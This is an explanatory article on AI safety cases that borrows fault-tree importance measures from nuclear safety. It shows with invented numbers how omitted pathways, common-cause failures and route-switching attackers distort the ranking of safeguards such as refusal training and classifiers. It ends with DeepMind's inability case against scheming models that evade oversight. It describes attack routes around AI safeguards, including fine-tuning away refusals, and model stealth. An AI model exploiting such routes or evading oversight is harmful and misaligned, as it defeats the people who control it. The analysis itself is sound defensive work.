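# How missing pathways in a safety case distort the ranking of AI safeguards

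## Safety cases, fault trees and measures of importance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write them for regulators, and since 2024 AI developers and government researchers have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI systems. A safety case usually relies on safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or running a second model, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous answers. A reviewer with limited time wants to know which safeguards matter most.

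Nuclear engineers have long used importance measures, which show how much each component matters to the total probability of an accident. To calculate them, engineers list the routes by which an accident could happen and put a probability on each step. The same arithmetic works for the safeguards around an AI system. It covers only the listed routes, so a missing route adds nothing to any of the numbers, however much it adds to the danger.

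AI researchers mostly borrow their definition of a safety case from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes its requirement that argument and evidence together make "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a given application and environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. In the paper's sketch of a case for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below $10^{-7}$ a year.

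The practice of writing safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Under that year's Nuclear Installations Act, a plant needs a licence to operate, and one standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the later spread through the explosion that killed 28 people on site at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the environmental disaster at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, and the British regulations that from 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report on their own major hazards. The offshore oil industry followed only after fires and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their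 sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The rules came into force on 31 May 1993, and operators submitted 215 safety cases, according to *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* in Oil & Gas Journal.

In all the British regimes Wilkinson describes, the operator writes the case and an independent regulator, which can prohibit the activity, challenges it. The operator has to show that it has identified and assessed all the relevant risks, which is a demanding requirement, and has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Wilkinson thinks preparing a case does more good than the finished document, and some of his best examples are of operators finding something they had missed. The operator of one 1970s platform, to which a pipeline had since been added, found long stretches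 of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications.

Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Practitioners mostly think they are effective, but critics argue that they often give false assurance because an adequate case is so difficult to write or review.

AI developers took up the idea in 2024. AISI noted that year that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its outline of rules for a future, more dangerous class of models, and that Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" one of its levels of mitigation. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) AISI thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, so it planned sketches that would each work through one safety method in detail.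 Several later sketches build on the framework in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024).

By 2026, safety cases for AI had appeared in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of global research priorities. They had also drawn criticism from safety engineers, whose field used safety cases first. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, object that AI researchers mostly argue for the safety of a finished model just before deployment, whereas the case for an aircraft engine rests on decisions its makers took throughout development. They add that it remains unclear which hazardous events an AI developer should identify. This affects any ranking of safeguards, because the ranking can reflect only the hazards that somebody identified.

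### From a claim to a fault tree

The claim "This system will not cause severe harm" is too broad to test. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers break it into narrower claims, such as "AI system weights won't leave the server" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). They recommend drawing the result in goal structuring notation, a kind of flow chart that places each claim above the claims that support it. The top claim holds if the claims beneath it all hold and together cover every way the harm could happen.

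A fault tree starts from the opposite end, with the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event. The analyst asks what could cause it, then what could cause those causes, and so on down to basic events small enough to be given a probability, such as a valve sticking or a classifier missing an answer. Gates join the events. Under an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. The safety argument depends on every one of its claims because any one of the alternative failures is enough to cause the harm. If the analyst forgets a branch, the claims about the other branches can all be true and well supported, and the harm can still happen through the missing one.

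A small constructed example shows the mechanics. A company offers a model through a chat window and through a batch interface, where customers submit requests in bulk. The harm is that at some point in a year the model gives an attacker usable instructions for a serious attack. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests. A classifier also checks every answer in the chat window, but on the batch interface refusal training stands alone. Suppose attackers are certain to try the chat window. Three basic events remain:

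- $R$: refusal training fails (probability $r = 0.1$);
- $C$: the classifier fails ($c = 0.05$);
- $T$: an attacker tries the batch interface ($t = 0.02$).

The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the events are independent of one another. The harm occurs if $R$ happens and at least one of $C$ and $T$ happens with it:

$$R \text{ AND } (C \text{ OR } T) \;=\; (R \text{ AND } C) \text{ OR } (R \text{ AND } T)$$

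The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets, $\{R, C\}$ and $\{R, T\}$, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. All three events together would also cause it, but that combination is not minimal because $R$ and $C$ are enough without $T$. Each minimal cut set here corresponds to one pathway, a route from an initiating event through the failure of one or more safeguards to the harm.

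Total risk follows from the same expression. The refusal training has to fail, and it must not be the case that the classifier works and the batch interface stays quiet:

$$Q = r\,[1-(1-c)(1-t)] = 0.1 \times (1 - 0.95 \times 0.98) = 0.0069$$

An analyst can also calculate the same probability by adding the probabilities of the cut sets. The first has probability $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$ and the second $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$. Their sum, 0.007, counts twice the case where all three events happen, so the analyst subtracts that case's probability, 0.0001, to get 0.0069. When failures are rare, this correction is small enough to ignore.

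Clymer and colleagues give rules for the same calculations that don't assume independence. Where two events must occur together, the analyst multiplies the probability of one by the probability of the other given that the first has occurred. Where either event is enough, the analyst calculates the probability that neither occurs, again allowing for any link between them, and subtracts it from one. Clymer and colleagues leave the use of probabilities optional, however, and most writers on AI safety cases don't use them. Feakins and colleagues found that the vast majority of analyses in this literature are qualitative, and they suspect that many quantitative methods will work poorly for systems this unpredictable. Analysts can still reason about cut sets without numbers, but they can't calculate importance measures, so any ranking a reviewer draws from a purely qualitative case is an informal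 version of what follows.

### Four measures of importance

$Q(1_i)$ is the risk when safeguard $i$ is certain to fail, and $Q(0_i)$ is the risk when it is certain to work. In the example, losing the refusal training gives $Q(1_R) = 0.069$, and perfect refusal training gives $Q(0_R) = 0$, because both pathways require it to fail. For the classifier, $Q(1_C) = 0.1$ and $Q(0_C) = 0.002$. Almost everything else comes from these four numbers and $Q$. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* gives the standard definitions.

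Fussell-Vesely importance, or FV, is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the safeguard's failure has occurred, given that the harm has occurred:

$$FV_i = \frac{P(\text{at least one minimal cut set containing } i \text{ occurs})}{Q}$$

Risk achievement worth (RAW), risk reduction worth (RRW) and Birnbaum importance ($B$) compare the present risk with the two extremes:

$$RAW_i = \frac{Q(1_i)}{Q}, \qquad RRW_i = \frac{Q}{Q(0_i)}, \qquad B_i = Q(1_i) - Q(0_i)$$

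| Measure | Refusal training | Classifier | What a reviewer learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV | 1.00 | 0.72 | where the computed risk now comes from |
| RAW | 10.0 | 14.5 | how many times higher the risk would be if the safeguard failed |
| RRW | infinite | 3.5 | how many times lower the risk would be if the safeguard never failed |
| Birnbaum | 0.069 | 0.098 | how far the risk moves for a given change in the safeguard's failure probability |

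The arithmetic is correct, but which safeguard ranks as most important depends on the measure. Refusal training comes first on FV and RRW because every pathway in the tree requires it to fail. The classifier comes first on RAW and Birnbaum because it is paired with a weaker safeguard. Without the classifier, the chat window depends on refusal training alone, which fails one time in ten, whereas removing refusal training raises the risk only to 0.069.

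The split follows a general pattern. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the measures in its lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* and finds that FV and RRW give the same rankings, while Birnbaum and RAW give nearly the same ones. The lecture also gives an alternative formula for FV, the safeguard's failure probability times its Birnbaum importance, divided by total risk. For the classifier, this formula gives 0.71 instead of 0.72 because the two cut sets overlap slightly. The lecture defines RAW as a difference, $Q(1_i) - Q$, and calls the ratio the "risk increase ratio", so two reports can give different RAW values for the same component and both be right.

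Birnbaum importance has a second reading that makes it useful for deciding where to spend money. Total risk is a straight line in each safeguard's failure probability $q_i$:

$$Q = q_i\,Q(1_i) + (1-q_i)\,Q(0_i)$$

The slope of that line is $Q(1_i) - Q(0_i)$, which is $B_i$. Cutting the classifier's failure probability by one percentage point therefore lowers the risk by 0.00098, and the same cut for refusal training lowers it by 0.00069. Yet if the company could halve either failure probability for the same price, it should choose refusal training, because that would lower the risk to 0.00345, while halving the classifier's would lower it only to 0.00445. The slope does not depend on the safeguard's current failure probability, which Haugen and Rausand say one may regard as a weakness of the measure.

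Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, show the same contrast on hardware. Their system has two redundant lines, each with a pump and a valve. Over 24 hours a pump fails with probability 0.069 and a valve with probability 0.047, and the whole system fails with probability 0.0128. All four components have a RAW of 8.84, since the loss of either the pump or the valve disables its line. FV separates them, at 0.61 for each pump and 0.41 for each valve, because the pumps break more often. (Borgonovo and Smith define FV as the chance that the component has failed, given that the system has. That can differ from the cut-set version when a component happens to be broken but played no part in the accident. On the two-safeguard tree the definitions agree.)

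People use such rankings partly to decide what they can stop examining. Borgonovo and Smith mention setting priorities for maintenance and quality assurance. Haugen and Rausand describe an analyst who computes Birnbaum importance from rough estimates, then gathers good data only for the highest-ranked events, because more effort on the lowest-ranked ones may be a waste of time. Wilkinson sees little gain in setting performance standards for systems that do little to reduce the overall risk. These uses are sensible if the fault tree is complete, but if it omits a pathway, a low score can lead reviewers to neglect the only safeguard blocking that pathway.

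### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty in these calculations is chance, which the model is meant to represent. For example, a pump may or may not start on a given day. The rest comes from what the analysts do not know. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) deals with this second kind in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), which calculate a system's risk from listed accident scenarios and their probabilities. The guidance distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, about the model and about completeness.

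Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. Perhaps the company tested its classifier against only a few attackers, and the true failure probability is 0.15. Total risk is then 0.0167, and the classifier's RAW drops from 14.5 to 6.0, below refusal training, which stays at 10. Uncertainty about one input can therefore reverse a ranking. The analyst can at least anticipate this by replacing the single value with a probability distribution and carrying it through the calculation. The NRC considers such methods fairly mature.

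Model uncertainty concerns the form of the tree, where experts can represent something in several ways and none is clearly more correct. In NRC's example, a system may need one pump or two in a particular accident, and the answer changes the gate at the top of that system's fault tree. For the chat service, the uncertainty might be whether refusal training and the classifier fail independently. If a request that defeats refusal training also gets past the classifier half the time, total risk is 0.051, more than seven times the original figure, though the tree looks the same. Analysts usually handle model uncertainty by running the calculation under rival assumptions. Importance measures help less because they come from what the NRC lecture calls "one-at-a-time" sensitivity calculations, in which the analyst changes one probability and keeps the rest of the tree fixed. NRC's guidance accordingly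 notes that importance analysis can explore doubts about the probabilities of basic events in a way that it cannot explore doubts about the logic connecting them.

Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model omits. Analysts can't capture it by widening a distribution or trying a different diagram. The NRC prefers to describe incompleteness as a limit on the model's scope, which leaves people uncertain about the full range of risks. Much depends on whether anyone knows about the gap.

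Analysts exclude some risks deliberately. They may judge a risk negligible, or lack the resources or methods to model it. A nuclear plant may have no assessment of earthquake risk, for example, or of accidents while the reactor is shut down. The NRC lecture lists sabotage, design errors and the effects of an organisation's safety culture among the recognised gaps. The company with the chat service might similarly declare the theft of the model's weights out of scope. A reviewer can see that exclusion and dispute it. The company can also use a bounding analysis to check whether the excluded risk would matter even under pessimistic assumptions. If theft could add at most 0.0002 a year, total risk stays below 0.0072.

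NRC states that bounding analysis works only for omissions that people know exist, and it leaves unknown ones to other defences, such as safety margins. The boundary is blurred, because the guidance's examples of known incompleteness include failure mechanisms that analysts left out because nobody had recognised that they might exist. The distinction still makes a large practical difference. A reviewer can start from a declared exclusion, but has only indirect evidence about a route that nobody has thought of, such as how hard and how well the developer looked for missing routes.

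Writers on AI safety cases concede that the search for pathways will be incomplete. Clymer and colleagues expect that a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome, so they ask developers to argue that the team is at least competitive with the attackers it stands in for. AISI similarly holds that a red team finding nothing counts for little without a positive argument that the search was reliable. Such arguments may well lower the chance that an important pathway is missing, but they don't identify which safeguards it would run through, which a ranking would need.

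Suppose a reviewer accepts the table above and tells the company to concentrate on refusal training, and a month later somebody finds a third pathway to the harm. This raises the total $Q$, which is the denominator of FV and RAW for both safeguards. Whether the safeguards change order depends on which of them, if any, the new pathway passes through and how much risk it carries. The reviewer could not have learned either from the original tree.

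## A worked example: three safeguards and a missing pathway

The effect of a missing pathway is easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand. The example below and its numbers are invented. The company resembles the one in the earlier example, but its business customers use a programming interface instead of the batch interface. Refusal training again covers every route and fails with probability 0.1. A classifier again checks the answers in the chat window, but now misses a dangerous one with probability 0.02. The programming interface has no classifier, but the company vets business customers before giving them access, and an attacker gets through the vetting with probability 0.05. The three safeguards fail independently.

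The company's risk model contains two pathways. On pathway 1, an attacker uses the chat window about once a year and succeeds if both refusal training and the classifier fail. On pathway 2, an attacker poses as a business customer about once every five years and succeeds if both vetting and refusal training fail.

$$\text{Pathway 1: } 1 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002 \qquad \text{Pathway 2: } 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

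The modelled risk is therefore 0.003 successful attacks a year, or about one every 333 years. These figures are expected numbers of attacks, not probabilities, so they can be added without subtracting any overlap.

| Safeguard | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.03 |
| Classifier | 0.67 | 33.7 | 0.10 |
| Customer vetting | 0.33 | 7.3 | 0.02 |

As in the earlier example, refusal training ranks first on FV, and the classifier ranks first on RAW and Birnbaum. Vetting ranks last on all three measures. Halving its failure probability would prevent 0.0005 attacks a year, compared with 0.001 for the classifier and 0.0015 for refusal training, so a reviewer would reasonably tell the company to work on the other two.

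### Three omissions

Suppose the company's engineers once put a test copy of the model on a server, with none of the three safeguards, and forgot about it. Attackers look for such servers about once a year, and the password on this one fails with probability 0.006. The true risk is then 0.009 a year, and two-thirds of it comes from a route missing from the risk model.

Adding this route cuts every FV to a third of its former value, giving 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11. RAW falls to 4.0, 11.9 and 3.1. A safeguard whose loss changes nothing has a RAW of 1, so RAW minus 1 measures the proportional increase in risk from losing a safeguard. This also falls to a third, from 9 to 3 for refusal training. Birnbaum importance doesn't change, because the difference between a perfect classifier and a useless one is still 0.1 attacks a year, whatever happens on the test server.

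The three safeguards keep their order on every measure, so a reviewer choosing among them would still choose correctly. But the most important safeguard is the password, which was never on the list. It has an FV of 0.67, a RAW of 111 and a Birnbaum importance of 1. Halving its failure probability would prevent 0.003 attacks a year, as many as making refusal training perfect would.

The same arithmetic appears in nuclear safety. *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes a reactor with a single accident sequence. Something goes wrong once in a hundred years, and the protection system then fails one time in a hundred, so the core damage frequency is $10^{-4}$ a year. The protection system has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100. The committee then adds a risk of $10^{-3}$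 a year from external events such as earthquakes, which bypass the system. FV drops to 0.09 and RAW to 10, although the protection system and everything it protects against are unchanged. Adding several more protection systems to the original sequence, by contrast, greatly reduces the risk but leaves FV and RAW at 1 and 100. Both measures are relative, so a reviewer also needs to know the total risk.

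An omitted pathway distorts the ranking more when it passes through only some of the listed safeguards. Suppose instead that business customers can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), and that an attacker can use this to remove the refusal training. Vetting is then the only safeguard on this route. If attackers try this once every five years, the route adds $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ attacks a year and total risk rises to 0.013.

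| Safeguard | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1.00 → 0.23 | 10.0 → 3.1 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| Classifier | 0.67 → 0.15 | 33.7 → 8.5 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Customer vetting | 0.33 → 0.85 | 7.3 → 17.1 | 0.02 → 0.22 |

Vetting goes from last to first on all three measures. Halving its failure probability would prevent 0.0055 attacks a year, eleven times the original model's estimate. A company that had cut back on vetting because of its low score would have weakened the only safeguard on its most dangerous route. Choosing more carefully among the three measures would not have helped, because vetting ranked last on all of them in the original model.

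The remaining omission is a weakness shared by two safeguards, rather than a new way in. Suppose the company trained both the model and the classifier on the same collection of dangerous requests, so that an unfamiliar style of request gets past both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If it adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, total risk is again 0.013. The ranking of the three safeguards doesn't change, but the estimated share of risk an improvement would remove is wrong. In the original model, a tenfold better classifier removes nine-tenths of the risk on pathway 1, or 0.0018 a year, which is 60% of the total. If the improvement doesn't affect the shared weakness, it still removes 0.0018 a year, but that is only 14% of 0.013.

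Adding the missing risk to the model doesn't fully solve this. The classifier's failure now contributes to 0.012 of the total 0.013, so its FV rises from 0.67 to 0.92. An analyst who took nine-tenths of that, as before, would expect the better classifier to cut risk by 83%. The analyst has to give the common cause its own place in the fault tree, where it has an FV of 0.77, and leave the classifier's independent failures with 0.15. Nine-tenths of 0.15 gives the correct 14%. RAW can mislead in a similar way. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that assuming one of two redundant systems has failed should also change the terms for common causes and for linked human errors, and it doubts that analysts manage this when they calculate RAW for hundreds of components. In a follow-up letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the committee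 adds that a group of components can matter a great deal when none of its members does individually.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much the chance of disaster depends on whether AI safeguards are linked in this way. A single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Five such techniques that fail independently bring the chance down to $10^{-10}$, but if they share a weakness, the true figure may be closer to 1%. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes such an overlap. A company can look for it by testing the classifier on requests that have already defeated refusal training. In the invented case, the classifier would miss about 11% of them, compared with the 2% that independence implies. Testing it on all dangerous requests would show a miss rate of about 3%, which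 few people would find alarming.

### How an omission changes each measure

All of these results follow from one way of writing the risk, which Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, use to compare the measures. Let $R$ now stand for the modelled risk and $q_i$ for the failure probability of safeguard $i$. Some routes require that safeguard to fail and the others don't, so

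$$R = a_i q_i + b_i$$

where $a_i q_i$ is the risk on the routes through the safeguard and $b_i$ is the risk on all the others. The three measures are then

$$FV_i = \frac{a_i q_i}{R}, \qquad B_i = a_i, \qquad RAW_i = \frac{a_i + b_i}{R} = 1 + FV_i\left(\frac{1}{q_i} - 1\right)$$

The last expression shows that RAW can be calculated from FV and the failure probability alone. For the classifier, RAW is $1 + 0.667 \times 49 = 33.7$, as in the table. When RAW and FV agree on a safeguard, a reviewer therefore has less independent support than it seems.

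Now let $Q$ be the omitted risk and $Q_i$ the part of it that passes through safeguard $i$. The true total is $R + Q$, and the risk through the safeguard is $R \cdot FV_i + Q_i$. Dividing one by the other gives the true FV:

$$FV_i^{\,\text{true}} = \frac{R \cdot FV_i + Q_i}{R + Q}$$

This is a weighted average of the safeguard's share of the modelled risk and its share of the omitted risk, $Q_i/Q$. If the omitted routes are spread over the safeguards in the same way as the modelled ones, FV doesn't change, however large the omission. The modelled FV is too high when the safeguard's share of the omitted risk is smaller than its share of the modelled risk, and too low when it is larger. The forgotten server has $Q_i = 0$ for all three safeguards, so including it multiplies each FV by $R/(R+Q) = 0.003/0.009 = 1/3$.

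The other two measures follow:

$$B_i^{\,\text{true}} = B_i + \frac{Q_i}{q_i}, \qquad RAW_i^{\,\text{true}} = 1 + FV_i^{\,\text{true}}\left(\frac{1}{q_i} - 1\right)$$

These two formulas assume that improving the safeguard lowers the omitted risk in proportion, which is true of the fine-tuning route but not of the common cause. Under that assumption, omitting a route can only make the model's Birnbaum importance too low. A high score from an incomplete model is therefore still evidence that a safeguard matters, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

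Laitonen and Niemelä, who work at Finland's nuclear regulator, recommend using Birnbaum importance together with the failure probability, in place of FV and RAW. Their main example is a pump, a valve and a pipe in series. When engineers add a second pump and valve in parallel, the system's failure probability drops from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe is as reliable as before, but its FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400 because the other risks are now smaller. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1. This is the reverse of the forgotten server case, and it supports their recommendation for missing routes that avoid a component. The measure can still be wrong when a missing route runs through the component, as with the fine-tuning route, where vetting's Birnbaum importance was too low by a factor of eleven.

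To find when two safeguards change places on FV, it is enough to compare the numerators, because both fractions have the same denominator. Safeguard $i$ overtakes safeguard $j$ when

$$Q_i - Q_j > R\,(FV_j - FV_i)$$

The total omitted risk doesn't affect the order of the two safeguards. Omitted routes that bypass both, or pass through both, can't change it. The order can change only if the omitted risk through one safeguard differs from the omitted risk through the other by more than the gap between them in the modelled risk.

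For vetting and the classifier, that gap is $0.003 \times (0.667 - 0.333) = 0.001$ attacks a year. If the safety case omits a pathway that only vetting guards, and that pathway adds 0.001 attacks a year, vetting ties with the classifier. At 0.002, it ties with refusal training. Vetting fails one time in twenty, so 0.001 attacks a year corresponds to 0.02 attempts a year, or one every fifty years. That rate is too low for any company to rule out from its own records.

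The tipping point is different for each measure:

| Omitted risk a year through vetting alone that brings it level with | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.0020 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| Classifier | 0.0010 | 0.0042 | 0.0040 |

On RAW and Birnbaum, vetting overtakes refusal training with very little omitted risk, but it needs about four times as much omitted risk to overtake the classifier as it does on FV. A reviewer judging how secure a ranking is must therefore consider which measure produced it. The 0.01 a year on the fine-tuning route is above every number in the table, so vetting came first on all three measures.

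Adding a newly found route to the model can introduce another error. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observes that analysts often assess fires, earthquakes and other less familiar risks with cautious assumptions, which inflate the estimates. Since the added risk goes into the denominator of FV, an exaggerated figure makes every safeguard on the other routes look less important than it is. If the password on the test server really failed with probability 0.001, but the company cautiously assumed 0.006, refusal training would have an FV of 0.33 instead of the correct 0.75.

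### Attackers who choose the easiest route

So far each route has had its own fixed rate of attempts, and the risks of the routes add up. That is reasonable for machinery, since strengthening a valve doesn't make a pump elsewhere fail more often, but attackers can look for another way in. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object on these grounds to how the US Department of Homeland Security estimated terrorism risk. They argue that the chance of an attack on a given target depends on what the attacker knows, and that the defender's experts can estimate it only from what they know themselves.

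Let $n_k$ be the number of attempts a year on route $k$, $p_k$ the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $N$ the total number of attempts. If the attempts are fixed, total risk is a sum. If every attacker knows the easiest route and takes it, only that route counts:

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_k n_k\,p_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{switching}} = N \max_k\, p_k$$

In the invented case, an attempt through the chat window succeeds with probability $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$, and an attempt through the programming interface succeeds with probability $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. If attackers make the same 1.2 attempts a year but all pose as business customers, the risk is $1.2 \times 0.005 = 0.006$, twice the modelled figure.

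| Change to the safeguards | Risk with fixed attempts | Risk with attackers who switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |
| Halve refusal training's failure probability | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |
| Halve the classifier's | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| Halve vetting's | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |
| Remove the classifier | 0.1010 | 0.1200 |

Improving the classifier would not reduce the risk now, because no attackers are using the chat window. Removing it would still greatly increase the risk, since the chat window would become the easiest route and attackers would move there. When attempts are fixed, Birnbaum importance gives both the slope of the risk and the difference in risk between a useless classifier and a perfect one. When attackers can switch routes, that difference is 0.114, but the slope at the classifier's present quality is zero. Spending money to improve the classifier because of the 0.114 would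 therefore be a waste.

Vetting came last on every measure, but halving its failure probability now reduces the risk as much as halving that of refusal training. Once vetting's failure probability falls to 0.02, both routes succeed 0.2% of the time, and improving vetting alone has no further effect. Refusal training is the only safeguard on both routes, so it is the only one whose improvement always reduces the risk.

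*Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues, 2022) solves both versions of the problem for a site such as a stadium, with an outer and an inner ring of sensors. In the fixed version, a known amount of contraband arrives on each path and the defender tries to catch as much as possible. In the adaptive version, the attacker sees the defences and picks the path with the lowest chance of detection, so the defender tries to maximise that lowest chance. When Asamov and colleagues raised the traffic on two of the nine outer paths tenfold, they had to recalculate the fixed solution. The adaptive solution stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, and they count this robustness as an advantage.

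Planning for an attacker who picks the easiest path protects the defender against wrong attempt rates, but not against a missing path. The lowest chance of detection is calculated only from the paths in the model, and the real attacker may know another. If attackers switch, the fine-tuning route, where an attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, raises the company's risk to $1.2 \times 0.05 = 0.06$ a year. That is twenty times the original estimate, whereas the same omission with fixed attempts raised it to 0.013. A route that people seldom try adds little risk when attempts are fixed, but attackers who switch will move to an omitted route as soon as its chance of success is above 0.005, however rarely it was used before. A harder route adds nothing, at least until the company strengthens the programming interface enough to make that route the easiest one left.

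Data on past attacks may not show which route is easiest. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did, so a defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Type B is therefore easier for both groups, and each group's success rate roughly doubles if better defences against A lead it to switch to B. The company's figure of 0.05 for vetting could mislead in the same way if it came mostly from attempts by clumsy impostors.

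Attackers may also do research before they choose. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. A conventional analysis assumes the attacker will choose B, so the defender spends the whole budget against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will turn to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the budget between the two saves 576,000. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender should choose measures that work well across the range of what an attacker might know. They also note that an attacker who obtains the defender's ranking can use it to pick a target, which bears on how much detail a company should publish.

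A patient attacker can do better than even the easiest single route suggests. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models attackers who change route mid-attack as their attempts fail. In one example, the attacker can take a slow but certain route, or complete a step that opens twenty further options, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. An attacker who treats these as twenty separate routes, each with its own first step, always takes the slow one and scores 0.082 on a scale that rewards fast success, compared with 0.177 for the best plan. Refusal training is such a shared step in the invented company, so a table of separate pathways understates the attacker's chances. An attacker who finds a wording that defeats it can try the chat window and the programming interface in turn, which raises the overall probability of success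 from 0.005 through the interface alone to $0.1 \times (1 - 0.98 \times 0.95) = 0.0069$.

One response is to use attacks to find where the defences are weak. In the simplified data centre analysed in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), the best defence makes the cheapest attack path as expensive as possible. Spending the whole budget on the database fails because the front end then costs nothing to attack, and spending it all on the front end leaves the database exposed. The paper shows that a defender who reacts to attacks can learn to approach the best defence. Learning this way would also uncover routes that nobody had listed, but it suits harms that a company can survive many times, and a safety case usually concerns harms that must not happen even once.

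Real attackers probably fall between the two extremes. Many don't know which route is easiest or won't try to find out, and some may give up when the obvious route closes. If half of the company's attackers switched and half did not, risk would be 0.0045 a year, and halving the classifier's failure probability would lower risk by 0.0005, half of the original estimate. But the direction of the error seems clear to Parnell, a risk analyst who warns in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and "may underestimate the risk".

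Some evidence suggests that people who misuse AI move between systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases in which attackers banned by OpenAI appeared to use several models. One influence operation, probably of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use different models at different points in their work. This looks more like a division of labour than like switching after a refusal, so it doesn't settle how many attackers would change route when a safeguard improves. It does show that attackers can use another developer's model, which bypasses refusal training, the classifier and vetting. The company can leave this route out of its safety case if it claims only that its own model won't give an attacker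 usable instructions, but it must include the route if it claims that the attack won't happen.

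## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, six outside reviewers argued that it omits several routes to severe harm. The case gives no failure probabilities and doesn't rank any safeguards, but its argument has the form of a small fault tree. Adding invented probabilities to that tree shows how the disputed routes could change a ranking of safeguards.

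The safety case is part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind. It addresses scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm even if its goals are wrong, which researchers call an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) had already described two forms of this argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to scheme, or that it could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. DeepMind makes the first argument, which leaves open whether the model could do harm without scheming.

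### Two abilities under an AND gate

DeepMind's top claim is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". One branch of the supporting argument is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in. The other branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. In a fault tree, the two abilities would sit under an AND gate, so DeepMind needs to show only that one of them is absent.

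DeepMind considers three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions. It argues that a model would need stealth to carry these out, and compares the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so DeepMind argues that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support its claim that the model would also need situational awareness, DeepMind cites what it calls expert consensus.

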